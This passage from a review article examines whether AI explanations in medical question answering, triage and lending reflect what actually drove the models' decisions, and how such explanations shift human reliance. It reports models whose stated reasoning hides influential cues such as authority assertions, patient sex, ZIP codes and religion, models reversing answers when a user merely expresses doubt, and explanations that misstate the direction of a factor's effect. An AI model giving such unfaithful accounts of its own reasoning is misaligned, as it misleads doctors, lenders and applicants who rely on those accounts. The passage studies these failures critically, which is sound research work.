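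That example plainly misstates the question. But the 72.9% also includes chains of thought that just don't mention the edit, and those can be accurate. If a patient's age made no difference to the answer, a faithful explanation need not mention it. The measure would be more useful if it separated reasoning that omits a new fact from reasoning that contradicts it.

Two further tests don't depend on what the reasoning mentions. Damaging the chain of thought left accuracy within 1.6 points for 11 of the 14 models, although they could still see the question and could have solved it again. Nine of the open-weight models did no better when they reasoned first than when they answered directly (the median difference was −0.4 points). The written reasoning seems unnecessary for those nine, but they are small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or 2024. The team couldn't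 check the reasoning of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the edited questions because it had stored only their answers.

Xu and colleagues use "decorative" in their title to mean that the reasoning doesn't drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than saying that the reasoning misdescribes what does drive it.

### Misleading context

Redundancy is no defence when an added cue changes the answer, so planted cues provide better evidence of unfaithful medical explanations than deletions do.

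Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two kinds of cue on 8,627 questions: a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. They then checked whether the models' visible responses mentioned the cue on 1,153 of the questions.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the evidence | Response omitted the assertion |
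|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

So the cue with no medical content was more persuasive and less often disclosed. The full reasoning traces, which are available only for the two open-weight models, mentioned the cue much more often. GPT-OSS-120B left it out of 2% to 6% of its traces, a rate similar to that in Young's hint test.

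The effect of an assertion depends on who makes it. GPT-5.4 became 71 points more likely to choose the asserted option when the cue came from an authority, 53 points more likely when no source was given, and 4 points more likely when it came from the patient. "I think this is reflux" is gentler than the cues in this experiment, but it comes from a doctor. A patient who typed the same guess at home would probably affect the recommendation less.

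The two cues also differed in how often responses that didn't mention them adopted the wrong answer. The rate was 61% to 88% for the assertion, depending on the model, but only 2% to 15% for the false evidence. Most responses that didn't mention the false evidence had ignored it, which is roughly the desired behavior.

To find out how a cue works when the reasoning never mentions it, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 reasoning traces of this kind from the smallest model. They cut each trace at various points, pasted the first part under the same question without the cue, and let the model finish 30 times. This resembles Zaman and Srivastava's test, which pasted in a whole chain of thought. The wrong answer became more likely than not about a third of the way through the trace when the cue was false evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. With false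 evidence, then, the reasoning did help cause the wrong answer, even though it never mentioned the cue behind it. The later rise with bare assertions is harder to interpret, because a model may settle on an answer late even without a cue, and the experiment had no traces produced without a cue for comparison.

A second model that read only the visible response caught at most 32% of the corrupted decisions when allowed false alarms on 5% of clean ones. It caught 78% when it read GPT-OSS-120B's trace and had guidance on what corruption looks like. The researchers wrote that guidance from the same data, so the 78% is probably too high.

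### X-rays and second thoughts

Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, extended this work to models that read chest X-rays. They altered the image or its accompanying text, then scored six models' explanations on whether the explanations identified what had caused the answer. The proprietary models scored 25.0% and the open-source models 1.4%, even though some of the open-source models were just as accurate. The gap in clinical fidelity was small, with the proprietary models at 36.1% and the open-source models at 31.7%.

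Moll and colleagues found that changes to the text shifted the explanations more than changes to the image did. This is worrying in radiology, where the image is the evidence and the text may be a colleague's unconfirmed impression. They also found that an explanation could acknowledge a planted cue and still not be grounded in the case. Four radiologists checked the automatic scoring, and their ratings agreed well with its scores for attribution (a rank correlation of 0.67), moderately with those for fidelity (0.39) and hardly at all with those for how confident an explanation sounded (0.09).

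An explanation can also change during a conversation. *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* used real intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database. Language models explained a prediction of whether a patient would die in hospital and stated whether they agreed with it. When the researchers then expressed doubt, models trained mainly to follow instructions often reversed their position. Reasoning models kept theirs more often, though not reliably.

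Nothing about the patient had changed between the two replies, so the model reversed its answer because the user expressed doubt, whatever clinical reasons it then gave. A doctor who asks "are you sure?" to test an explanation may only be giving the model another hint.

### Prompting and training

McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, tested whether varying the prompts, worked examples and training of GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama 3 models could improve their explanations. For each concept in a question, they measured how much changing it altered the answer and how often the explanation cited it, then calculated the correlation between the two. A score of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts in line with their effects, and 0 means no relation.

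Without worked examples, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.17 on MedQA, Llama 70B 0.22 and Llama 8B 0.29. Their accuracy ran in the opposite order, at 92%, 78% and 44%. Asking for the explanation only after the answer lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score to 0.06 but raised Llama 8B's to 0.42. Adding ten worked examples raised GPT-4.1-mini's score slightly but did not raise Llama 70B's. The clearest result was that models with instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, scored higher than untuned ones: 0.22 against 0.08 for Llama 70B and 0.29 against 0.02 for Llama 8B.

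The evidence from McMillan and colleagues is too weak to support their recommendation to treat the prompt as a safety control. They used only 20 evaluation questions per dataset, and the 90% interval for GPT-4.1-mini's score of 0.17 runs from −0.11 to 0.47. Nearly all the medical intervals include zero and overlap one another. Redundancy also affects these results, because if a strong model keeps its answer whichever concept changes, all the effects are close to zero and there is little variation to correlate. The paper acknowledges that instruction tuning may also have helped partly by making the models' output tidier and easier to score.

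A later method changes the answer to fit the explanation. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question and explain its answer. They then delete everything in the question that the explanation didn't credit and ask again in a fresh conversation. On general-knowledge questions with planted hints, a similar correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another.

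In the chest-pain case, this method would delete "I think this is reflux" and produce a recommendation without it, which is more useful than disclosing the remark's influence. But Luo and colleagues didn't test the method on medical questions, where it carries a risk. If the first explanation omitted the woman's diabetes, the second recommendation would not account for it.

### Sex, income and race

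Medical records already include details such as a patient's sex and address, so a tester doesn't have to plant them. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same complaint, varying only the patient's age and sex: two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Each model answered 30 times per version, and the table gives the share of answers that sent the patient to an emergency room.

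| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Wong's explanation is that the models settle on a different diagnosis for young women, idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure around the brain with no tumour or other known cause. It mostly affects women of childbearing age. The models then treat it as needing only an ordinary appointment, although it can permanently damage eyesight. This explanation is too simple for Claude, which mentioned the condition for every 25-year-old of either sex. For the men, it also listed a possible mass in 97% of its answers.

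The young woman would therefore read a plausible diagnosis and a sensible-sounding plan. Even if everything in them were true, she couldn't tell that a man with her symptoms would probably have gone to hospital. Sex is a legitimate clue to the diagnosis here, but Wong objects that the symptoms are urgent under either diagnosis. That seems right, though no clinicians reviewed the models' recommendations, and Wong counted diagnoses rather than mentions of sex in the reasoning.

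In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) measured the effect of income directly by giving models the same symptoms with either a statement about the patient's circumstances or only a US ZIP code. Gemini sent 23% of patients who lived in "one of the nicer postcodes" to the emergency room and 73% of those in public housing, though it rated the danger almost the same for both groups. The gap between the extreme groups was 37 percentage points for Claude and 13 for GPT-5.4-mini.

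When only a ZIP code indicated whether patients lived in a poor or rich area, Gemini referred 75.1% of those from poor areas and 63.7% of those from rich ones. Its referral rate was higher for the poor area in all six pairs of areas. Claude and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable difference. None of 2,100 Gemini explanations mentioned income, cost, access to care, location or the ZIP code, and all of them listed the same clinical warning signs.

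This is a very clear example of unstated influence, and the redundancy objection doesn't apply to it. Unexpectedly, poorer patients got the more urgent advice. Wong suggests that the advice reflects an assumption that these patients can't easily see a doctor later, which could be a good reason if it were stated. Instructing the model to ignore where the patient lives cut the gap from 11.4 points to 5.8. However, the test covered only one set of symptoms, and ZIP codes also correlate with race, so income may not fully explain the gap.

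The most careful recent test found no significant effect of race. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six pain cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. They varied the patient's race (four options) and sex (two), sometimes stating them and sometimes implying them only through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings were equivalent to within one point out of ten. The results for decisions about strong opioids were less certain, and a smaller first study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 points.

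The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient did. For the same White male patients, the share of responses that gave the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

Young and Matthews also insist on rerunning the identical prompt to count how often the answer changes by itself, a control that many audits lack. They cite work in which a clinical agent changed its action in 8.7% of such repeats, and in 17.9% when the decision involved controlled substances. Another study they review found that adding demographic details changed 20.3% of answers to MedQA questions. Without a rerun for comparison, nobody can tell how many of those changes were due to the demographic details. Wong's largest gaps are well beyond this random variation, because they come from repeated runs of every version.

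These results are compatible because they concern different symptoms, decisions and models. We can't infer from them whether a given product is biased.

### Exam questions and real patients

Exam questions differ from real cases in ways that affect these tests. Examiners choose facts that point to one best answer, so exam cases probably contain more redundant clues than real ones. That would make the evidence a model cites seem to affect its answers less than it does in practice. But real patient records also contain much more information that could influence an answer without appearing in the explanation. For example, Linzmayer and Elhadad describe a wrong diagnosis that clinicians copy from note to note until it reads as established history.

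Exam scores don't transfer well to real cases. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews work by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's success on exam items only weakly predicted its success on real cases. The ranking of models could even reverse. In another study the paper cites, 21 models did best at the final diagnosis, which is what exam questions mostly test, and worst at the early stage, when a doctor should keep several possibilities open.

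*SUP-MIMIC* (2026) is closer to clinical practice. It pairs real intensive-care patients who look alike but have different diagnoses, and others who look different but share one. The thirteen models tested could be accurate on single patients but inconsistent across a pair, sometimes because they relied on shortcuts. Unlike deletion tests, the look-alike pairs provide a realistic change that should alter the answer. However, the benchmark scores only the diagnoses, not the reasons models give for them.

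Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study that tested faithfulness by removing evidence, and it used multiple-choice questions, as do the studies by Bolla and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. Faithfulness has hardly been measured for free-text advice based on a patient's full record, though the method of changing the input would work there too. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) took real British patients' profiles, inserted one line giving the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black, and ran each version three times with everything else the same.

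## Evidence from lending and eligibility decisions

A loan file is easier to test than a patient's record because it is a table with the same columns for every applicant. A researcher can change one entry, run the model again and see how much the estimated risk changes. Much of the research on lending compares a model's stated reasons with SHAP values, which are calculated by automating a version of this procedure.

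### How SHAP values are calculated

Suppose a model estimates a man's risk of default from two inputs, his debts and his recent credit applications. Its average estimate for all applicants is 9%. Given only his debts, with the other input filled in from other applicants' files, it estimates 12%. Given only his credit applications, it estimates 10%, and given both, 17%. If the debts go in first, they add 3 percentage points and the applications then add 5. If the applications go in first, they add 1 point and the debts then add 7. An input's SHAP value is the average of what it adds over the possible orders, so the debts get 5 points and the applications 3, which add up to the 8-point difference from the average estimate.

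Twenty-one inputs can be ordered in about 51 billion billion ways, so programs sample only a few of the orders. The result also depends on which other applicants' data is used to fill in the missing values. A SHAP value is therefore an estimate, and when it differs from a model's stated reason, the SHAP value may be wrong.

Different attribution methods can also give different answers. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-scoring system and compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to a model's outputs for cases similar to the one being explained. Eight features appeared in both methods' top ten, but their order was only weakly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.43), and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

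Pratama and Tseng also worry that income raised the estimated risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the other half, which they liken to a coin flip. They seem to have misread this result. If higher incomes lower the risk, income should count in favour of applicants who earn more than most and against those who earn less, so a sensible model would produce a split near half.

### When the language model decides

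In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three small open-weight models borrowers' files from LendingClub, a US online lender, and asked for the probability that each loan would be repaid. The usual score for such estimates is the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen unrepaid one, with guessing scoring 0.5. The language models scored between 0.61 and 0.67, while LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program trained on the same kind of files, scored 0.73.

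The researchers also asked each model whether a given feature helps or hurts repayment, and compared the replies with the model's SHAP values. The replies from all three models were that a high debt-to-income ratio hurts. But for Gemma-2-9B, the SHAP values showed that high ratios raised the estimated chance of repayment. Heavy debts would have raised an applicant's score from Gemma, while the model's explanation would have been that they lowered it. The replies of all three models matched their SHAP values on the other feature the researchers examined closely, LendingClub's own risk grade.

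AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, extended the comparison to four models and three tasks: predicting whether a Polish company would go bankrupt, whether a borrower would repay, and whether a Hong Kong finance worker's licence would lapse. The model had to label each numerical feature's effect "positive", "neutral" or "negative" and give a brief reason. The researchers worked out the true direction from the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values in 250 cases. The table gives the share of features for which the model's answer matched that direction, compared with about 33% for guessing.

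| Model | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loan repayment (12) | Licence expiry (15) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 65% | 67% | 40% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30% | 58% | 53% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 58% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30% | 25% | 33% | 29% |

These scores are poor, but the wording of the prompt may have caused some of the disagreement. The researchers asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task", and in the bankruptcy task the "positive" class was going bankrupt. An answer of "positive" for retained earnings may have meant that they are good for the company, but the scoring would have counted it as a claim that they cause bankruptcy. Both mismatches that the researchers plot in detail come from the bankruptcy task. In each, the model's answer was "positive", but the SHAP values showed a strong effect in the opposite direction.

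The prompt also named only the feature and the task, without showing the model an applicant or asking about its own estimates. The study therefore tests whether a model's general beliefs about finance match the way it scores files. A lender who asks why one applicant was refused may get a better or worse answer than these percentages suggest. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models respond to words such as "cash" and "profit" in the feature names, and propose neutral labels to reduce this bias. They also acknowledge that their SHAP values, which are based on four sampled orders and five typical cases, could change with other settings.

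Yuan, Zhang and Ma (2025), in *Exploring the Reliability of Self-Explanation and Its Relationship with Classification*, looked for errors in models' explanations. The researchers, who work at American Express, had three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters judge 100 applicants from a public German credit dataset. Depending on the model and the group of applicants, 16% to 32% of the explanations contained a factual error, and 52% to 82% contradicted themselves, for example by citing a bad attribute in favour of a good rating. These checks do not measure whether the explanations were faithful to how the models reached their decisions.

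The paper's statistics don't support its further claim that flawed explanations went with wrong answers, a link that would let a lender treat a bad explanation as a warning. With 50 cases and two yes-or-no questions (was the explanation flawed, and was the answer wrong?), a chi-squared test for a relationship can't produce a value above 50, yet the paper reports values as high as 96. The figures fit a different test, of whether the four possible combinations are equally common, which can give a significant result even when there is no relationship. Judging from the published numbers for one group of 50, Llama-3.2-3B was right about half the time whether or not its explanation contained a factual error.

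### Influences that the model doesn't mention

Counterfactual tests avoid the problems with SHAP because they compare two actual decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated such tests for seven models and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. One language model read a few applications and proposed factors that might affect a decision. For each factor, a program produced two versions of every application, and the model under test approved or rejected both. The researchers reported a factor as an unstated bias if it had a statistically significant effect on approvals and the model cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

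Adding one sentence about the applicant's religion shifted Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, its explanation for rejecting the first version was the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and its explanation for approving the second was that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect that religion affected the decision.

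Random variation can't easily account for the 3.7 points, because it would change about as many decisions in one direction as in the other. But the disclosure rate may have been higher than 12.4% in the cases where religion was decisive, because some of the decisions would have changed on a second run anyway, and explanations of those needn't mention religion.

The same method showed that several models favoured job applicants with Black-sounding names by roughly 3 to 4 points. As with Gemini's more urgent advice to poorer patients, the bias was the opposite of what most people would expect, so an auditor who looked only for discrimination against minorities would have missed it.

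Counting approvals also misses any influence too weak to reverse a decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a more sensitive test for mortgage decisions. The model must answer "A" for approval or "B" for denial, and the researchers compare the scores it assigns to the two letters for Black and White applicants in the same credit-score band. A difference in the letter scores can reveal an effect of race even when both applicants get the same answer.

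### A mortgage model trained to explain itself

LEXMA, the mortgage model that writes its explanation before its decision, is the most serious attempt to link the two. During training, Cheng and colleagues rewarded its entire output, including the reasoning and explanation, whenever its decision matched the real lender's. The version for loan officers matched 84.5% of lenders' decisions, compared with 88.1% for the best gradient-boosting model and 63.9% for GPT-5. Approving every applicant would have matched about 75%.

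Three experienced loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanations to the untrained base model's in 24 of 30 comparisons, and members of the public did so in 418 of 536. But the base model got only about 63% of its decisions right, so some raters may have been choosing the better decision rather than the better explanation. The professionals' ratings rose most for whether the reasons fitted the decision and the file, from 2.2 to 3.9 out of 5.

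None of this shows that the explanations are faithful, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether they were. Writing the explanation first doesn't ensure that it influences the decision, and the training rewards any explanation followed by a correct decision. A direct test would be to replace LEXMA's explanation with one that gives the opposite reasons, let the model finish, and see whether the decision changes.

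The published precision and recall also cast doubt on the claim that training the model's tone left its decisions essentially unchanged. They imply that the officers' version approved about 74% of the test applications and the applicants' version about 88%. Before the tone training, the applicants' version approved about 75%. The two versions must therefore have made opposite decisions on at least one application in eight, so an officer could read a well-argued case for denial while the applicant read a polite note of approval.

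### When the language model is a narrator

A language model has an easier task when it is explaining another system's decision and the prompt includes the attributions. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference the attributions make. They trained two scoring models on LendingClub data, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) and a gradient-boosting model, and asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rank the features behind each prediction.

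When the prompt contained the correct ranking, the models reproduced it in all but one of 3,000 outputs, where Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". This is limited evidence, since the prompt told the models to copy a list of names exactly. They didn't have to write a sentence or state whether a feature had helped or hurt the applicant.

The models did badly when the prompt contained only the applicant's details and the predicted risk. They had to name the four most important of 24 features, and they identified between 10% and 23% of the right ones for the gradient-boosting model and between 6% and 20% for the logistic regression. Picking four features at random would get about 17%. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4-turbo had the best results, at 38% for gradient boosting and 52% for the logistic regression.

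The scoring was somewhat harsh because the list contained near-duplicates, such as the loan amount and the monthly payment. A model that named one got no points if the reference ranking had the other. Even so, a lender shouldn't ask a language model to guess why a scoring model refused someone. The language model will give common reasons for refusal, which may have nothing to do with the applicant's score.

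In *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models*, Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues (2026) generated prose explanations for US mortgages with three language models and three kinds of scoring system. Some of the scoring systems also used data on the connections between loans. The explanations reliably named the influential factors but were less reliable about whether a factor had raised or lowered the risk. How well an explanation matched the evidence depended more on the scoring system and its attributions than on the choice of language model, so a lender may gain little by switching to a better language model.

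An explanation that gets the direction of a factor's effect wrong can be worse than one that omits the factor. The man who applied for $12,000 had a clean payment record, which lowered his estimated risk by 1 point. If his refusal letter listed "your payment record" among the reasons, it would name a factor that did affect his score, but he would go looking for missed payments that don't exist.

Pratama and Tseng document a case of this kind. A 34-year-old tenant who earned $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and their scoring system estimated a 94% risk of default. The attributions gave the size of the loan far more weight than any other factor. Phi-2, the 2.7-billion-parameter language model that wrote the explanation, did not mention the loan's size. It attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income, housing and business plans, although according to the attributions,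 age, income and business plans had lowered the risk. The prompt had listed the strongest factors, stated whether each raised or lowered the risk, and instructed the model to describe those effects.

Pratama and Tseng make clear that one explanation from a small, old model doesn't show how often narrators fail. They think Phi-2's general associations about credit, such as ventures being risky, overrode the figures in the prompt. The case does show that careful instructions aren't enough. A program could have caught all of these errors by comparing the text with the attributions.

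Such a comparison would not catch a gap in the attributions themselves. In the same scoring system, a previous default on the applicant's record ranked sixteenth of 17 features. Previous defaults still matter because they help determine the loan's grade, which ranked second, but the attributions assign that influence to the grade. An accurate explanation of the attributions would mention a refused applicant's poor grade but not the default behind it. The prompt also included only the four strongest factors, which on average made up 72% of the total attribution. The refused man's recent credit applications could be left out of his letter either when the attributions are calculated or when factors are selected for the prompt.

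### True reasons that don't help

A true explanation of a refusal may not tell applicants everything they would have to change to get a different decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example from US public housing. A family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home that it could live in. Either fact bars the family under the federal rules. Given the rules and the application, the model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit, and cited the correct regulation. This explanation was true, but if the family brings its assets below $100,000 and applies again, the housing authority will still refuse it because of the home.

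Arunkumar V calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites, without a change in what the person is asking for, would reverse the decision. To say when this happens, he defines a reason as a set of facts that is enough to cause the refusal whatever the other facts are, with nothing in the set to spare. If *C* is the set of cited facts that the person may change, and *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are all the reasons for the refusal, then:

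$$\text{the explanation is recourse-valid} \iff C \cap R_i \neq \varnothing \text{ for every } i$$

The explanation must include at least one fact from every reason. If it leaves out a reason entirely, the person can change everything in the explanation and still be refused for that reason. An explanation that gives a single reason is therefore enough only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason. The two reasons for refusing the family, its assets and its home, have no fact in common, so neither is enough alone.

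Reasons for refusal can overlap. A lender might refuse anyone who has high debts and a new job, and also anyone who has high debts and many recent credit applications. If a man with all three problems gets a letter that cites his debts and his new job, the letter is recourse-valid, because paying off the debts would remove both grounds for refusal. But if he keeps the debts and waits until his job is no longer new, the lender will refuse him again because of his debts and credit applications. Recourse validity requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, so the share of explanations that are recourse-valid is an upper bound on how often their advice succeeds.

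Arunkumar V tested 20 models on seven sets of rules. Three cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid, four control access to computer systems, and none concerns credit. In six of the seven, when a refusal had two or more reasons, fixing only one was almost never enough to reverse it. The models produced 141,750 explanations. Another language model extracted the facts each one cited, and because the rules are exact, a program could then calculate whether the explanation was recourse-valid.

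When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether the explanation gave a true reason was no better than chance at finding the explanations that failed (AUROC 0.49). Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the person refused even if they had acted on the explanation. The same check worked well for refusals with only one reason, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the smaller models.

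Using a language model as the judge helped only when it was asked about the result of acting on an explanation. When Arunkumar V asked three models whether the reasons in an explanation were true, they gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations and could barely tell the useful ones from the rest. When he asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

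Better models did much better at writing the explanations, too. On refusals with several reasons, the share of recourse-valid explanations was:

- 0.92 to 0.99 for five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI
- 0.44 to 0.97 for open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters
- 0.23 to 0.70 for open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters

The frontier models' average fell to 0.84 when there were four or more reasons. Telling a model to name every rule behind the refusal raised the share by between 0.14 and 0.61 for all 14 open models that had started below 0.90. Asking what the person should change, which seems a more natural request, made almost no difference in the three small models Arunkumar V tried it on.

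A model also needs to be given the rules. Without them, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 0.97 to 0.58 overall, and from 1.00 to 0.15 on public housing. A model explaining another system's decision is in the same position if it knows the decision but not how the system reached it.

Actual advice did worse than these figures suggest. When 13 of the models addressed the refused person directly, between 8% and 56% of their explanations contained changes that would have worked exactly as written, although 37% to 95% were recourse-valid. In the three benefit programmes, no advice could have worked for between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons, because they depended on facts that the applicant can't reasonably change, such as citizenship. These percentages count every combination of facts equally, so they aren't shares of real applicants. The study didn't measure whether models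 tell such people that nothing they can do will help.

How far the results apply to credit depends on how the lender decides. A scoring model combines many factors, so a large enough improvement in one can make up for weakness in another. A man who pays off his debts may get his loan despite his recent credit applications. Fixed cut-offs work like the housing rules. If a lender refuses everyone below a minimum income and everyone with a recent bankruptcy, an applicant who has both problems but is told about only one is in the same position as the family, because fixing that problem alone would not get the loan approved.

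### The smallest change

When a language model makes a decision, an applicant could ask it what would have changed its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can answer this question. They used three simple prediction tasks: whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, so the researchers could run every possible case through each model and find exactly where its answer changed. They then asked each of seven models to alter a case so that the model's own prediction would reverse, and checked the result by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

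The altered cases nearly always reversed the prediction, but only because the models changed far too much. OpenAI's o3 reversed the prediction every time, but on the house-price task it overshot by an average of 42% of the full range of the data. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it often gave the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. On average, the models found the smallest sufficient change in 2.9% of cases.

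When the researchers explicitly asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models changed too little. On the income task, the share of altered cases that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. The models found the smallest change in 14.9% of cases on average, and none exceeded 32% on any task. Inconsistent predictions don't explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its unsuccessful changes failed under every wording.

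These tasks weren't loan decisions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Arunkumar V cites later work in which larger models made these mistakes less often. But both kinds of mistake would harm a borrower. If the model's advice is to clear all his debts when paying off $2,000 would have been enough, he may give up. If the advice is to pay off $500, he will pay it and be refused again.

A lender with a separate scoring model doesn't need a language model to work out what would reverse a refusal. A program can rerun the applicant's file with lower debts or fewer recent applications until the estimated risk falls below the lender's limit, then pass the result to a language model to explain. The explanation can still be wrong. When Arunkumar V gave three small models the smallest change that would reverse a refusal, the advice they wrote worked as written in only 30% to 69% of their explanations.

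## How explanations change people's judgement

A bad explanation causes harm when someone acts on it. A doctor who reads a model's flawed argument for discharging a woman with chest pain may send her home, or may notice the flaw and keep her in hospital. Testing the model alone cannot predict which the doctor will do, so researchers show people explanations and record what they decide.

### Reliance, trust and accuracy

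Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts a system's correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. People can overrule a system they rate highly or follow the recommendations of one they dislike.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to reliance too. Take an invented model that is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. Its users either accept its answer or set it aside and work the case out alone. When they work alone they are right 60% of the time, sometimes because they arrive back at the model's answer. Explanations make them accept more answers of both kinds:

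| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 75% |
| Correct decisions when the model is right (of 800) | 704 | 752 |
| Correct decisions when the model is wrong (of 200) | 60 | 30 |
| Overall accuracy | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Accuracy on the model's errors | 30% | 15% |

The 704 correct decisions consist of 560 accepted answers plus 60% of the 240 cases that users worked out alone. Explanations add 48 correct decisions and remove 30, so average accuracy improves even though users catch half as many of the model's mistakes. If those 30 are missed heart attacks and the 48 are avoided repeat tests, the harm outweighs the benefit. With the same acceptance rates, explanations would also lower overall accuracy if the model were right less than about 71% of the time. Users who accepted every answer would be right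 80% of the time, more often than either group, but would catch none of the model's mistakes.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with the prediction of a conventional model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. Others could also explore explanations of it through a dashboard, a scripted chatbot or an agent running on GPT-4. The explanations included SHAP values and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction.

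When participants had been right at first and the model was wrong, those who saw only the prediction kept their right answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for those who saw the dashboard and 11% for those who used the GPT-4 agent. People given explanations were also somewhat more likely to give up a wrong answer for a right prediction (35% with the prediction alone, 50% with the dashboard, 48% with the agent), but neither increase was statistically significant. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 62% with the prediction alone, 65% with the dashboard and 63% with the agent.

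Each participant saw only three wrong predictions, so the individual scores are crude, and the team added the GPT-4 group after registering its study plan. But the drop is large. People who used the agent also spent the longest on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 22 for people given no explanations. Their lists of important features matched the SHAP ranking less well than those of people who used the other explanation tools, which suggests they understood the scoring model less.

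Research on explanations in medical imaging has measured trust more often than safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 33 studies that measured explanations' effect on trust. Of these, 24 had positive results, though more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. It counts only six studies that measured the effect on safety, two with positive results and two with negative.

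### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine on 4 August 2026) provides the best comparison of expert and lay readers. In the first of its two experiments, 623 members of the public used an image classifier to help them decide whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier was right on ten and wrong on two.

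Everyone saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation of the prediction by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V did not make the predictions itself. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of help raised or lowered people's accuracy compared with working unaided.

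| Help shown | Overall | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

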